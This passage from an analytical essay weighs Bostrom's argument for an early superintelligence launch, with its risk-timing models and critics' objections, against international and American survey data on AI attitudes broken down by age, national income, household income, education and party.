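But if about 70 years makes a full life and later years add little, the old have little to gain from launching AI, and the young could lose decades they were due. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whether an 80-year-old's claim to several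 more centuries outweighs a child's claim to reach 70.

### Objections and replies

Critics objected most to the assumption that only existing people count. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this focus startling because Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish the importance of people in the far future. He accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while leaving himself a way out, since Bostrom can always attribute the conclusion to the person-affecting view. Other critics argued that if past generations had reasoned the same way, they would have staked humanity's future on any slim hope of immortality, and people living now might never have been born.

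In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He said it may be one component of a more complicated ethics, and he wanted to work out what it implies by itself. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now, so the view approximates actual politics better than one that weighs all possible people equally. Critics fairly answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any.

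In the basic waiting model, even a modest concern for later generations justifies a longer wait before launching AI. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year. The best time to launch is then after about 9 years, when the risk is 32%. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 22 years, by which time the risk would be 16%. An earlier timing model, in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Such actors could use better safety techniques to launch sooner, so these techniques might not lower the total risk.

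It is less clear whether concern for family favors an earlier or a later launch. An old person might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake. Bostrom answers that the young also love their parents and grandparents, who need an early launch, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out.

That symmetry is doubtful for people who care about their families. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how the risks of extinction and ordinary death affect people's patience, treats the two as equivalent for someone who is purely selfish. For someone who cares about their offspring, surviving children partly make up for the parent's own death because they enjoy what the parent leaves behind, but extinction kills the children too. A grandmother who dies at 85 without having seen superintelligence loses the chance of a much longer life but still has descendants. If superintelligence is launched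 and causes extinction, she loses both. Concern for their descendants should therefore make many old people more cautious than the table implies.

Another group of critics argued that there are alternatives to superintelligence or death on the usual schedule. Medicine might extend life with help from narrower AI systems, and some people hope that doctors will one day revive preserved bodies or brains. The paper does consider a fall in ordinary death rates. If people could be confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safe launch, and fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year delay at today's death rates. The critics complain that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although the case for haste depends on it. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity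 medicine would justify a longer wait, but said that it had been slow so far.

Critics also asked why everyone should expect to get the treatments, a question that matters a great deal for the poor. Suppose a man in a poor country has a remaining life expectancy of 20 years, and the treatments take 20 years to reach him. If his risk of dying stays constant, he has about a 37% chance of living to receive them, yet he bears the full risk of extinction on the day of the launch. The paper acknowledges that citizens of the leading country, or the people who carry out the launch, might gain more than others, but treats the question as outside its scope. The claim that poor people should want AI sooner therefore assumes, as Jones's result about income does, that they share in the gains.

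Häggström also suspects that most people would find the offer of a thousand-year life absurd if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse, and he thinks that AI builders should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. When critics made a similar point about the surgery analogy, Bostrom replied that one can analyse a patient's options without deciding who should make the choice.

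### Do older people want AI sooner?

Surveys mostly find that older people are less eager for AI than younger people, although they would be the most eager for advanced AI if opinion followed Bostrom's account of narrow self-interest. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew Research Center polling in 25 countries. In at least 18 of them, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In Greece, 59% of the older group and 18% of the younger group felt this way, and in Brazil, 60% and 32% did. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria were among the countries with no significant age gap.

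Familiarity may explain part of the difference. In Greece, 68% of people under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. Older respondents in several countries were also less likely to answer the question.

In the United States the age gap has nearly disappeared. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share of each age group who are more concerned than excited:

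| Age | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Part of the 2026 pattern fits the theory, because adults under 30 have more years to lose than those aged 50 to 64 and are now more concerned. But the over-65s, who have the least time to wait, are as concerned as any other group. The gap in concern between the oldest and youngest groups also shrank from 20 points to 4 between 2024 and 2026, too fast for changes in remaining lifespan to explain. Worry about jobs is a more likely cause. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years. A European Commission survey, which The Next Web reported in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026), also found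 that fear of displacement was highest among younger, poorer and less educated workers.

Bostrom's argument is about timing, which concern about AI in daily life doesn't measure directly. Pew asked a question closer to timing in February 2026. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 61% and 65% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. If older people felt that they were running out of time, their answers should have differed somewhat from younger people's, but the answers barely vary with age.

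The same survey suggests why. Only 17% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years, slightly fewer than among under-30s (20%), and 29% were unsure. Most older Americans evidently don't think AI might save their lives, so they have no selfish reason to want it sooner, however few years they have left.

Bostrom notes in a footnote to the section on distribution that people's stated preferences need not follow their narrow interests. Groups may disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is or how good life after it would be. People may care about their grandchildren or about generations not yet born, and some want the technology for profit or glory. They may also misunderstand their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable.

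These are all reasonable qualifications to an argument about what people's interests are, and the surveys can't refute that argument, because it is not a forecast of opinion. But it has no predictive value as an explanation of opinion, because someone could use it to explain any result, citing self-interest if older people are keen on AI and the half a dozen reasons in the footnote if they are worried.

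To test whether older people want AI sooner because it might extend their lives, researchers could ask people how likely AI is to lengthen their own lives and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, then compare old and young respondents who give the same answers. Among those who expect large medical gains, the old should want AI sooner. Better still, researchers could run an experiment in which they describe a plausible AI-driven treatment for ageing to a random half of the sample and see whether support for faster development rises most among older people. Haselswerdt's findings on Medicare cuts give some reason to expect an effect.

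Illness would be a better test of self-interest than age. A healthy 70-year-old may have 20 years left, while a 40-year-old with an incurable cancer may have two. Sick and healthy people of the same age have also grown up with the same technology. If people with a fatal disease who believe AI could cure it are no keener on faster AI development than healthy people their age, then narrow self-interest is a poor guide to opinion on the pace of AI.

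## Attitudes in rich and poor countries

Most of the support for the privilege version of the material claim comes from comparisons between countries. Before ChatGPT was released, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, found that people in developing countries, as ranked by the Human Development Index, were more optimistic about AI's future effects. After a survey in 31 countries, the polling company Ipsos (2023) called the divide between enthusiastic emerging markets and wary high-income countries a constant. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found the divide again, with people in Asia and Latin America more likely on average to see more benefits than drawbacks.

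The size of the gap in attitudes between rich and poor countries depends a great deal on who asks the question and how, and so does the strength of the case that income explains it.

### The main surveys

Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Most North American and European countries combined low excitement about AI with high nervousness. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia.

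Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, summarise a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The study surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Trust meant being willing to rely on an AI system's output or to give it information. In advanced economies 39% of people trusted AI, compared with 57% in emerging ones. Half of the people in emerging economies thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. In advanced economies 38% thought so, while 37% thought the risks were greater.

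The UN Development Programme surveyed 21 countries for its 2025 report on human development. Conceição (2025), in *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?*, says that about two-thirds of respondents in countries with low, medium and high human development expected to use AI in education, health and work within a year. Startup Daily, a business news site, reported that 60% of all respondents hoped for a positive effect on employment and 13% feared job losses. These figures show high expectations in poorer countries but are less useful for comparing them with rich ones, because the two-thirds figure excludes the richest countries, which the Human Development Index puts in a fourth category, "very high".

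The Economics Observatory describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which people in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's effect on the economy. These expectations are closer to a material interest than general feelings about AI are, because they concern what people think they or their compatriots will gain.

The 25-country Pew survey cited earlier for the age gaps in Greece and Brazil shows a weaker pattern. Poushter and colleagues report that in the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, but Brazil was close behind at 48%. It was lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

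### How closely opinion follows income

In an earlier round of Ipsos data, every country with a GDP per person below about $36,000, adjusted for local prices, expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. This income threshold is roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile. According to the Economics Observatory, the most cautious countries were all richer than that, although Singapore was rich and strongly optimistic.

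*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) reanalysed the Melbourne averages for the 47 countries and found that whether a country is an emerging economy accounts for 44% of the variation between countries in trust, 53% in acceptance of AI, and 58% in belief that AI systems are trustworthy. These are strong relationships by the standards of social science. But the difference in opinion is smaller than 39% against 57% suggests. On a seven-point scale of trust, the average was about 3.8 in advanced economies and 4.5 in emerging ones, just either side of the midpoint.

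An "emerging" economy is also not necessarily a poor one. Gillespie and colleagues name six emerging economies where favourable attitudes are strongest and most consistent: China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The World Bank classifies the last two as high-income, so a low standard of living can't explain why Emiratis trust AI.

Emerging economies also tend to have less democratic governments. A democracy index alone accounts for 47% of the variation in trust, slightly more than emerging status does, and controlling for it cuts the emerging countries' lead in trust by about 40%. When Kiss and Rosa-García also include AI literacy, age, education and GDP per person, most of the lead disappears. National income may still matter, because GDP per person is among the factors held constant. A regression on only 47 countries is unlikely to cleanly separate the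 effects of wealth, democracy, age and education, which are closely correlated.

The exceptions differ between surveys. Among advanced economies, the Melbourne study found comparatively favourable attitudes in Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia, but the Economics Observatory lists Norway and Switzerland among the most cautious countries in the Ipsos data. The evidence is more consistent for Israel and Singapore. Israel had the largest share of mainly excited people in the Pew survey (29%), and Singapore was favourable in both the Melbourne and Ipsos data.

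South Korea is a different kind of exception. Few South Koreans are mainly concerned, but only 22% are mainly excited, and 61% feel both equally. Brazil is also an exception, because it is a middle-income country but Brazilians are about as worried as Australians.

### Why Pew's pattern is so faint

Averaging Pew's results within two groups of countries shows how little is left of the divide:

| Average across | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
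|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 middle-income countries | 32% | 41% | 16% | 12% |
| 16 high-income countries | 36% | 45% | 16% | 3% |

Excitement is the same in middle-income and high-income countries. Concern is about five points higher in the high-income countries, but people there are also much more likely to give an answer. In India, 26% of respondents chose none of the three options, and in Nigeria and Turkey about 20% did. Counting only the people who answered, 35% are mainly concerned in the average middle-income country and 37% in the average high-income one. Concern varies far more among the high-income countries, from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States.

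Pew's results differ from Ipsos's partly because the two ask different questions. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so a person who feels both can agree with both statements. Pew asks people to weigh excitement against concern. In spring 2025, Ipsos found Indonesians among the most excited people in the world, while Pew, interviewing in the same months, found only 14% of them more excited than concerned and 32% more concerned than excited. But another 49% told Pew that they felt both equally, and most of those people could truthfully have told Ipsos that AI excited them.

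Another weakness of agree-or-disagree questions is that some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read. If this habit is more common in some countries, the results will show differences in opinion that don't exist. The habit can't explain the whole Ipsos pattern, though, because people who agree out of habit should agree that AI makes them nervous as readily as that it excites them. In both China and Indonesia, fewer than half said it made them nervous.

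The samples also differ, because Ipsos and the Melbourne team recruit people online. An online panel can come fairly close to representing all adults in a rich country, where nearly everyone uses the internet, but in a poor country it reaches mainly educated people in cities. The AI Index notes that the Melbourne study's Nigerian respondents were more urban and more highly educated than Nigerians in general. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four countries, warns that online samples in India over-represent urban people, educated people and office workers.

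The people whom online surveys miss probably like AI less than those they reach. In the Melbourne study, people with higher incomes and university degrees were more likely to trust AI. Pew found more excitement about AI among people who are online almost constantly. Suppose that a fifth of a poor country's adults are educated city dwellers, and that 70% of them trust AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. The true national figure is 54%. If educated city dwellers make up four-fifths of the online sample, the survey will report 66%. The survey of the rich country with which it is compared will have a much smaller error.

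Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between advanced and emerging economies remained after they controlled for age and education. This supports the pattern, because it means educated young Nigerians in the sample trusted AI more than educated young Germans did. But it doesn't show what Nigerians with little schooling and no internet connection think, and they are a large part of the population whose poverty is supposed to explain the result.

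Pew's method avoids most of this problem, because its interviewers visited people in person in all nine middle-income countries. In 15 of the 16 rich countries, however, Pew used the telephone or an established panel whose members mostly answer online. Israel, the only rich country with face-to-face interviews, had an unusually high share of missing answers for a rich country (16%). Some of the difference in missing answers between rich and middle-income countries may therefore come from the interview method rather than income.

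Ipsos and Pew also survey different countries. Ipsos covers China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, which are among the most optimistic about AI. Of these, Pew covered only Indonesia, but it also surveyed Kenya and Nigeria, where the public knows much less about AI.

Differences in how much people know about AI complicate every survey on this subject. In the Pew data, the correlation between GDP per person and the share of people who have heard a lot about AI is 0.81 (1 would be a perfect correlation). The share was 47% in the United States and 12% in Kenya. Almost half of Kenyans (49%) had heard nothing about AI, yet only 9% gave none of the three answers about how they felt about it. At least 40% of Kenyan adults must therefore have expressed a feeling about something they said they had heard nothing about. Their answers may reflect a general attitude to new technology, or to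 the interviewer, more than any calculation of what AI would do for them.

Together, the surveys support the claim that educated, connected people in many emerging economies are more favourable to AI than similar people in most rich countries. The usual, broader claim that poor populations as a whole are more favourable is much less certain.

### Three material explanations

The study of 14,000 workers offers three reasons why workers in more developed countries might be less optimistic about AI. AI could help poorer countries skip stages of development and make up for scarce skills. Richer countries have more of the office and service work that generative AI can do. And workers who know more about information technology may be more aware of its dangers. All three explanations would make attitudes depend on people's circumstances, but they lead to different predictions.

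**Scarce services.** People in poorer countries mention shortages of teachers and doctors when they explain their hopes for AI, as would be expected if those shortages make AI attractive. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company's Claude model interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries in December 2025. Respondents in low- and middle-income countries readily brought up the lack of teachers and the cost of private tutors, and hoped that AI could break the link between wealth and good schooling. An entrepreneur in Cameroon, who could not afford many failures, used AI for design, marketing and cybersecurity work and called it "an equalizer". Practitioners interviewed for *Understanding AI and power* similarly hoped that AI would help with health, farming and public services in West Africa, and with teacher shortages in South American schools.

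All these people had already chosen to use AI or to work on it, so they can show that the motive exists but not how common it is. A better test would compare attitudes with the supply of services. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) has suitable data. It analyses the answers of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, who said in 2023 whether they would let an AI doctor diagnose them, let an AI teach their child, discuss a minor mental health problem with a chatbot or use an AI companion for daily tasks. After the researchers adjusted for personal factors such as anxiety, optimism and trust in online information, willingness still differed between countries by nearly 30 percentage points. If scarcity matters, willingness to see an AI doctor should be highest where human doctors are fewest, even among people equally willing to use an AI companion. The overall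 ranking gives this idea little support, because people were most willing to accept the companion and least willing to accept the doctor, although going without a doctor is much worse than going without a companion.

Expected growth may matter more than any particular service. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that the countries where people are most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where people most expect it to help the economy. This fits Jones's model, in which people who expect faster growth should accept more risk. It is not very strong evidence, because people who like AI for any reason will tend to expect it to help the economy.

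**Office work.** The premise of this explanation is sound. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* reports that AI is less likely to affect jobs in low-income countries than in high-income ones. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares 37 countries and finds that those where senior professionals earn more tend to be less optimistic about AI. The correlation is −0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. It doesn't show that the professionals' jobs are the reason, because high professional salaries are also a sign of a rich country.

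Comparing rich countries with each other is more useful because it holds the standard of living roughly constant. Denmark and Britain are both prosperous, and most people in both work in services. In *What is Work For?*, Danes who expected AI to be good for the economy outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 24 percentage points. In Britain, people who expected AI to be bad for jobs outnumbered those who expected it to be good for them by 36 points, and only 14% expected its economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. The two questions may not have been identical, but the gap is too large for a small difference in wording to explain. Danes were also the least afraid of losing their own jobs to AI. The prospect of losing office work seems to worry people much more in some countries than in others, perhaps because losing a job causes more hardship in some places, or because people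 differ in whether they expect a share of the gains.

The online samples give another reason to doubt that exposure to AI alone causes anxiety. In India, these surveys may reach mostly office workers, whose work AI is most able to do. Yet India is one of the six emerging economies with the most consistently favourable attitudes. Its office workers may expect AI to help them win work rather than lose it. That would still be a material interest, but it would depend on expected gains rather than on how much office work a country has.

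**Experience.** The third explanation assumes that people in rich countries have used AI more, but the evidence conflicts. In the Melbourne study, 80% of people in emerging economies said they used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. But in Anthropic's records of actual use, a country with 1% higher GDP per person used Claude about 0.7% more, relative to its working-age population. The AI Index likewise reports that adoption across whole populations rises with national income. Online sampling probably explains most of the contradiction. Nigerians who answer online surveys use AI a great deal, but they are a minority of the country's population.

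People in rich countries probably do have more experience of AI, but it's doubtful that experience makes them warier. The five countries with the highest use of Claude for their size were Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, and three of those are the best-known exceptions to the tendency for rich countries to be worried. Australia, where 49% of people are mainly concerned, fits the explanation better. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between the share who have heard a lot about AI and the share who are mainly concerned is only about 0.36. Japan had the highest share who had heard a lot (53%), but a below-average share who were mainly concerned (28%). In Brazil, 22% had heard a lot and 48% were mainly concerned.

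The claim that experience with AI makes people more cautious is about individuals, so it should be tested by comparing people within countries. Those comparisons mostly go against it. Pew found a link between awareness of AI and excitement about it, and the Melbourne study found that training and knowledge were associated with greater trust. This could be because people who like AI seek it out, but the findings don't suggest that familiarity generally makes people more suspicious.

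In the same study, Gillespie and colleagues also report that views and experiences of AI's risks were similar across countries, which casts doubt on the idea that people in rich countries see dangers that those in poorer ones overlook. Worldwide, 79% of respondents were concerned about harmful outcomes such as cyberattacks, disinformation, lost privacy or lost jobs, and 43% had experienced or witnessed many such outcomes. People in emerging economies reported more benefits, so they may be weighing much the same dangers against a larger expected gain. That would fit the material claim, and it would not require them to think AI is less dangerous than people in richer countries do.

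Changes in attitudes over time are hard to explain by standard of living. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people in the Ipsos surveys who thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. None of these countries became poorer or short of doctors on a scale that could account for this, and all three remained less favourable than parts of Asia and Latin America. In India, the share of people whom AI makes nervous rose by 14 points in a single year, the largest increase anywhere, while excitement rose by only 2. National income changes slowly, so it may help to explain why countries started from different levels, but something else must explain why attitudes changed this fast. Growing familiarity with AI products is one possible explanation, but it would have to account for both the more favourable views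 in Germany and the increased nervousness in India.

### From products to policy

Most of these questions are about products, services and daily life, not AI safety. Even among the Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed, the most common worry was that AI gives unreliable answers (27%), ahead of its effect on jobs (22%). The headline questions in the big cross-national surveys don't cover extinction or whether companies should slow down development. The questions closest to AI safety are about regulation, and on those the divide between rich and poor countries looks quite different.

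In the Melbourne study, 70% of people said that AI needs regulation, including majorities in almost all of the 47 countries. A clear majority in every country supported international laws. People in emerging economies evidently want AI regulated even though they are enthusiastic about it. Countries differ more on whether existing laws are sufficient. Overall, 43% of people thought they were, and people in emerging economies were more likely to think so than those in advanced ones. This could reflect greater confidence in their governments as easily as a greater willingness to take risks.

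In a survey that Ipsos (2026) conducted for Google, people had to prioritize either advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI or protecting industries through regulation. The AI Index gives results for 19 countries. Support for advancement was highest in Nigeria (71%), followed by South Korea (70%) and Japan and Poland (both 67%). Most people preferred protection only in South Africa and India, two of the poorest countries on the list, where 47% and 46% chose advancement. The United States (53%), Canada (52%) and Australia (52%) fell in between. Support for advancement averaged 58% in both the five middle-income countries and the 14 high-income ones.

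Five countries are too few to establish that income makes no difference, and these samples may have the same bias towards educated city dwellers. Google also has an interest in the answer, and the question asks people to choose between advancing medicine and protecting industries, which leaves no obvious option for someone who wants safety tests on powerful models. Still, if greater need generally made people in poorer countries less willing to restrain AI, they should have chosen scientific and medical progress at least slightly more often than people in rich countries. A direct test would offer people in rich and poor countries a specific trade, such as a five-year delay in new medical treatments for a lower chance of catastrophe, and compare the answers of those who think a catastrophe equally likely.

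## Income and education within countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI in the world, so the United States is a good place to check whether better-off people within a rich country are more wary of it. McClain and Park report that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who are more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%.

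Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In a September poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Support for safety rules is even broader. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, also found that Americans want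 to slow AI but not to stop it.

With majorities this large, rich and poor can't be on opposite sides. Only 9% of people opposed the safety standards. Even if all of them were in the richest fifth, fewer than half of that fifth would be opposed. Income can still affect how many people in each group agree and why.

### The gaps in an American poll

An earlier poll with the same title, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives results by household income. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults in March:

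| | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | 26% | 38% | 37% | 52% |
| More good than harm in health care | 34% | 47% | 46% | 66% |
| More good than harm in education | 26% | 31% | 24% | 34% |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 29% | 35% | 36% | 52% |
| Very concerned about AI | 40% | 39% | 39% | 31% |
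| AI will reduce job opportunities | 72% | 76% | 71% | 63% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 74% | 74% | 77% | 75% |

People in the richest households are twice as likely as those in the poorest to expect more good than harm from AI in their daily lives, a difference of 26 points, and they are 23 points more likely to be excited about it. But opinion doesn't rise steadily with income. The two middle groups gave almost identical answers, although one earns about twice as much as the other. Higher earners were also more positive in a Fox News poll of voters in April 2026, in which 54% of those with household incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters.

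Richer people are less worried too, but the difference is smaller. The richest group is 9 percentage points less likely to be very concerned, and the gap shrinks to 3 points if we include those who are "somewhat concerned". The question is about AI in general, so we can't tell from these figures whether rich or poor Americans are more likely to expect a disaster.

The gap disappears on regulation, where about three-quarters of every income group think the government is doing too little. 87% of the richest group and 76% of the poorest wanted either a ban on AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements or compulsory disclosure of their use. Part of that 11-point gap arises because poorer respondents more often gave no opinion. Among people who gave one, the figures were 90% and 84%.

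This fits poorly with both versions of the material claim. The richest Americans are the most hopeful about AI, when they should be the gloomiest if comfort makes people wary. The poorest Americans want regulation no more than anyone else does, although they should be the keenest on it if people who feel threatened by AI want it restrained.

Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so income can't change its salience by many percentage points. In July 2026, 4% of voters surveyed for the news outlet Puck (2026) named AI as the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country, while 45% named the cost of living. The richer and poorer halves of the electorate could therefore differ by at most 8 points on AI, and only if nobody in one half chose it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was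 likely to cause human extinction, yet nearly all of that group left AI out of their top two issues. Voters may still take AI into account when a pollster raises it. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI.

The figures for the richest group in the March poll are imprecise. The margin of error for the whole sample is 3.3 points. If an eighth of respondents were in households earning more than $200,000, the margin for that group would be about 9 points. A 26-point gap is too large to be the result of sampling error, but the real difference on regulation, where the poll found a 1-point gap, could be several points in either direction.

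The gap in sentiment may also be narrowing. Quinnipiac University's equivalent poll a year earlier (2025) found that 60% of the richest group and 26% of the poorest expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. The poorest group's figure hasn't changed since, but the richest group's has fallen to 52%, cutting the gap from 34 points to 26. The share of the richest group who expect more harm rose from 30% to 41%. Some of this may be chance, because each poll reaches few rich people, but rich Americans' optimism about AI evidently depends on more than being rich.

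### Graduates feel more of both

Income and education tend to go together, but they relate differently to opinion on AI. In the March poll, 43% of four-year college graduates were excited about AI, compared with 31% of other adults, and 86% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 77%. Adults without a four-year degree were more likely to say they were not excited at all, and also more likely to say they were not concerned at all.

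Pew's single question would not capture this difference, because a graduate who feels a lot of both excitement and concern could choose the same middle answer as a non-graduate who feels little of either.

Graduates were also more likely to want regulation, with about 80% saying the government was doing too little, compared with 71% of people without a degree. This is consistent with better-off people liking AI more and also wanting more rules for it, although the pattern in this poll is clearer for education than for income. People who expect AI to become important have reason to look forward to it and to want it regulated.

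### Support for regulation in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a study of regulatory preferences, finds a clear link between those preferences and income. In December 2025 its researchers surveyed 14,239 people online in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how strongly people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average answer was 5.28.

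The researchers then divided respondents into low, middle and high incomes, using separate brackets for each country, and estimated how support varied with income within countries. Middle-income respondents scored 0.39 points higher than low-income respondents, and high-income respondents scored 0.62 points higher than low-income respondents. For example, the model predicts a score of 4.4 for a young British man who has little education and a low income, is outside the labour force, knows little about AI and sees it as more of an opportunity than a risk. It predicts 5.0 for an otherwise identical man with a high income.

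The researchers also estimated the odds that a person agrees at all, meaning a score of 5 or more. A high income multiplies those odds by about 2.6. If 70% of low-income people agreed, about 86% of otherwise similar high-income people would too.

Income still matters after controlling for beliefs about risk, knowledge of AI, age, gender, education, occupation, ideology, and trust in government and technology firms. The estimate for high income (0.62) is about as large as that for seeing AI as mainly a risk to society instead of mainly an opportunity (0.63), and more than twice that for good factual knowledge of AI (0.26).

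The overall gap between rich and poor could be somewhat different, because the model excludes any effect that income has through those beliefs. If high-income people were 20 percentage points less likely to see AI as mainly a risk, and correspondingly more likely to see it as mainly an opportunity, their average support would fall by 0.13 points, leaving a gap of about 0.5. Risk beliefs alone would cancel the gap only if nearly all low-income people and almost no high-income people saw AI as mainly a risk.

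Careless answers are a more serious worry. About 39% of respondents failed a check that they had read a question's instructions. People who click at random will average 4, the midpoint of the scale. If careful respondents average 6, and low-income people are 10 percentage points more likely to answer carelessly, carelessness alone would create an income gap of 0.2 points, a third of the estimate. Carelessness would also inflate the positive estimates for education and knowledge.

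Differences in the questions and samples may explain why Quinnipiac University found almost no income gap on regulation in the United States. Agreeing that AI requires regulation is a judgement of principle, whereas saying the government isn't doing enough is partly a judgement of the people in power. In March 2026, with a Republican president in office, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government wasn't doing enough. The seven-country estimates also pool all the respondents, so they don't describe the United States, Britain or Germany specifically. India probably influences them heavily, because its sample has many people at both ends of the income scale.

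### Regulation for what?

Someone can think AI requires regulation without wanting it slowed down or made safer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also includes an experiment on what people want regulation to do. Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed it, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. Respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed to protect people rather than strengthen innovation.

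The researchers compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for governments over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. So the elite were the most likely to say that AI needs regulation, but less likely to say that the purpose of regulation should be safety.

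The comparison can't isolate the effect of income, because the elite also differ from everyone else in education and occupation. The researchers had not planned the comparison before collecting the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. However, both differences are far larger than sampling error would usually produce.

People in richer countries put more weight on safety, although better-off people within countries put less weight on it. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weakest in India and China. An analyst with only the national averages might commit the ecological fallacy and predict that safety would appeal most to the rich, and a campaign based on that prediction would target the wrong people.

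### Income compared with gender and party

The size of the income gap in the March poll is easier to judge next to other divisions among Americans. These are the differences in percentage points:

| | Over $200,000 minus under $50,000 | Degree minus no degree | Men minus women | Republicans minus Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More good than harm in daily life | +26 | +9 | +16 | +7 |
| Very or somewhat excited | +23 | +12 | +9 | +7 |
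| Very concerned | −9 | +1 | −12 | −21 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | −9 | +5 | −9 | −17 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | +1 | +9 | −3 | −29 |

Opinions on whether AI will do people good differ most by income, while worry about AI and opinions on regulating it differ most by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a party gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

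However, the table overstates the importance of income relative to gender, because it compares only the highest and lowest income groups, while the gender column includes nearly the whole population. A fairer comparison would split households at $100,000. Suppose the two groups below that line are equal in size, and the $100,000–200,000 group is twice as large as the group above $200,000. Then 32% of people below the line and 42% of those above it expect more good than harm in their daily lives. That 10-point gap is smaller than the 16-point gap between men and women.

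The seven-country study gives a different ranking for regulation, with income mattering much more than gender or ideology. Its estimate for gender is almost exactly zero, and people on the left and right differ by only about 0.13 points. Party and ideology aren't the same thing, and American parties may differ more in their confidence in the current government than on whether AI needs rules.

### Why richer people might expect more from AI

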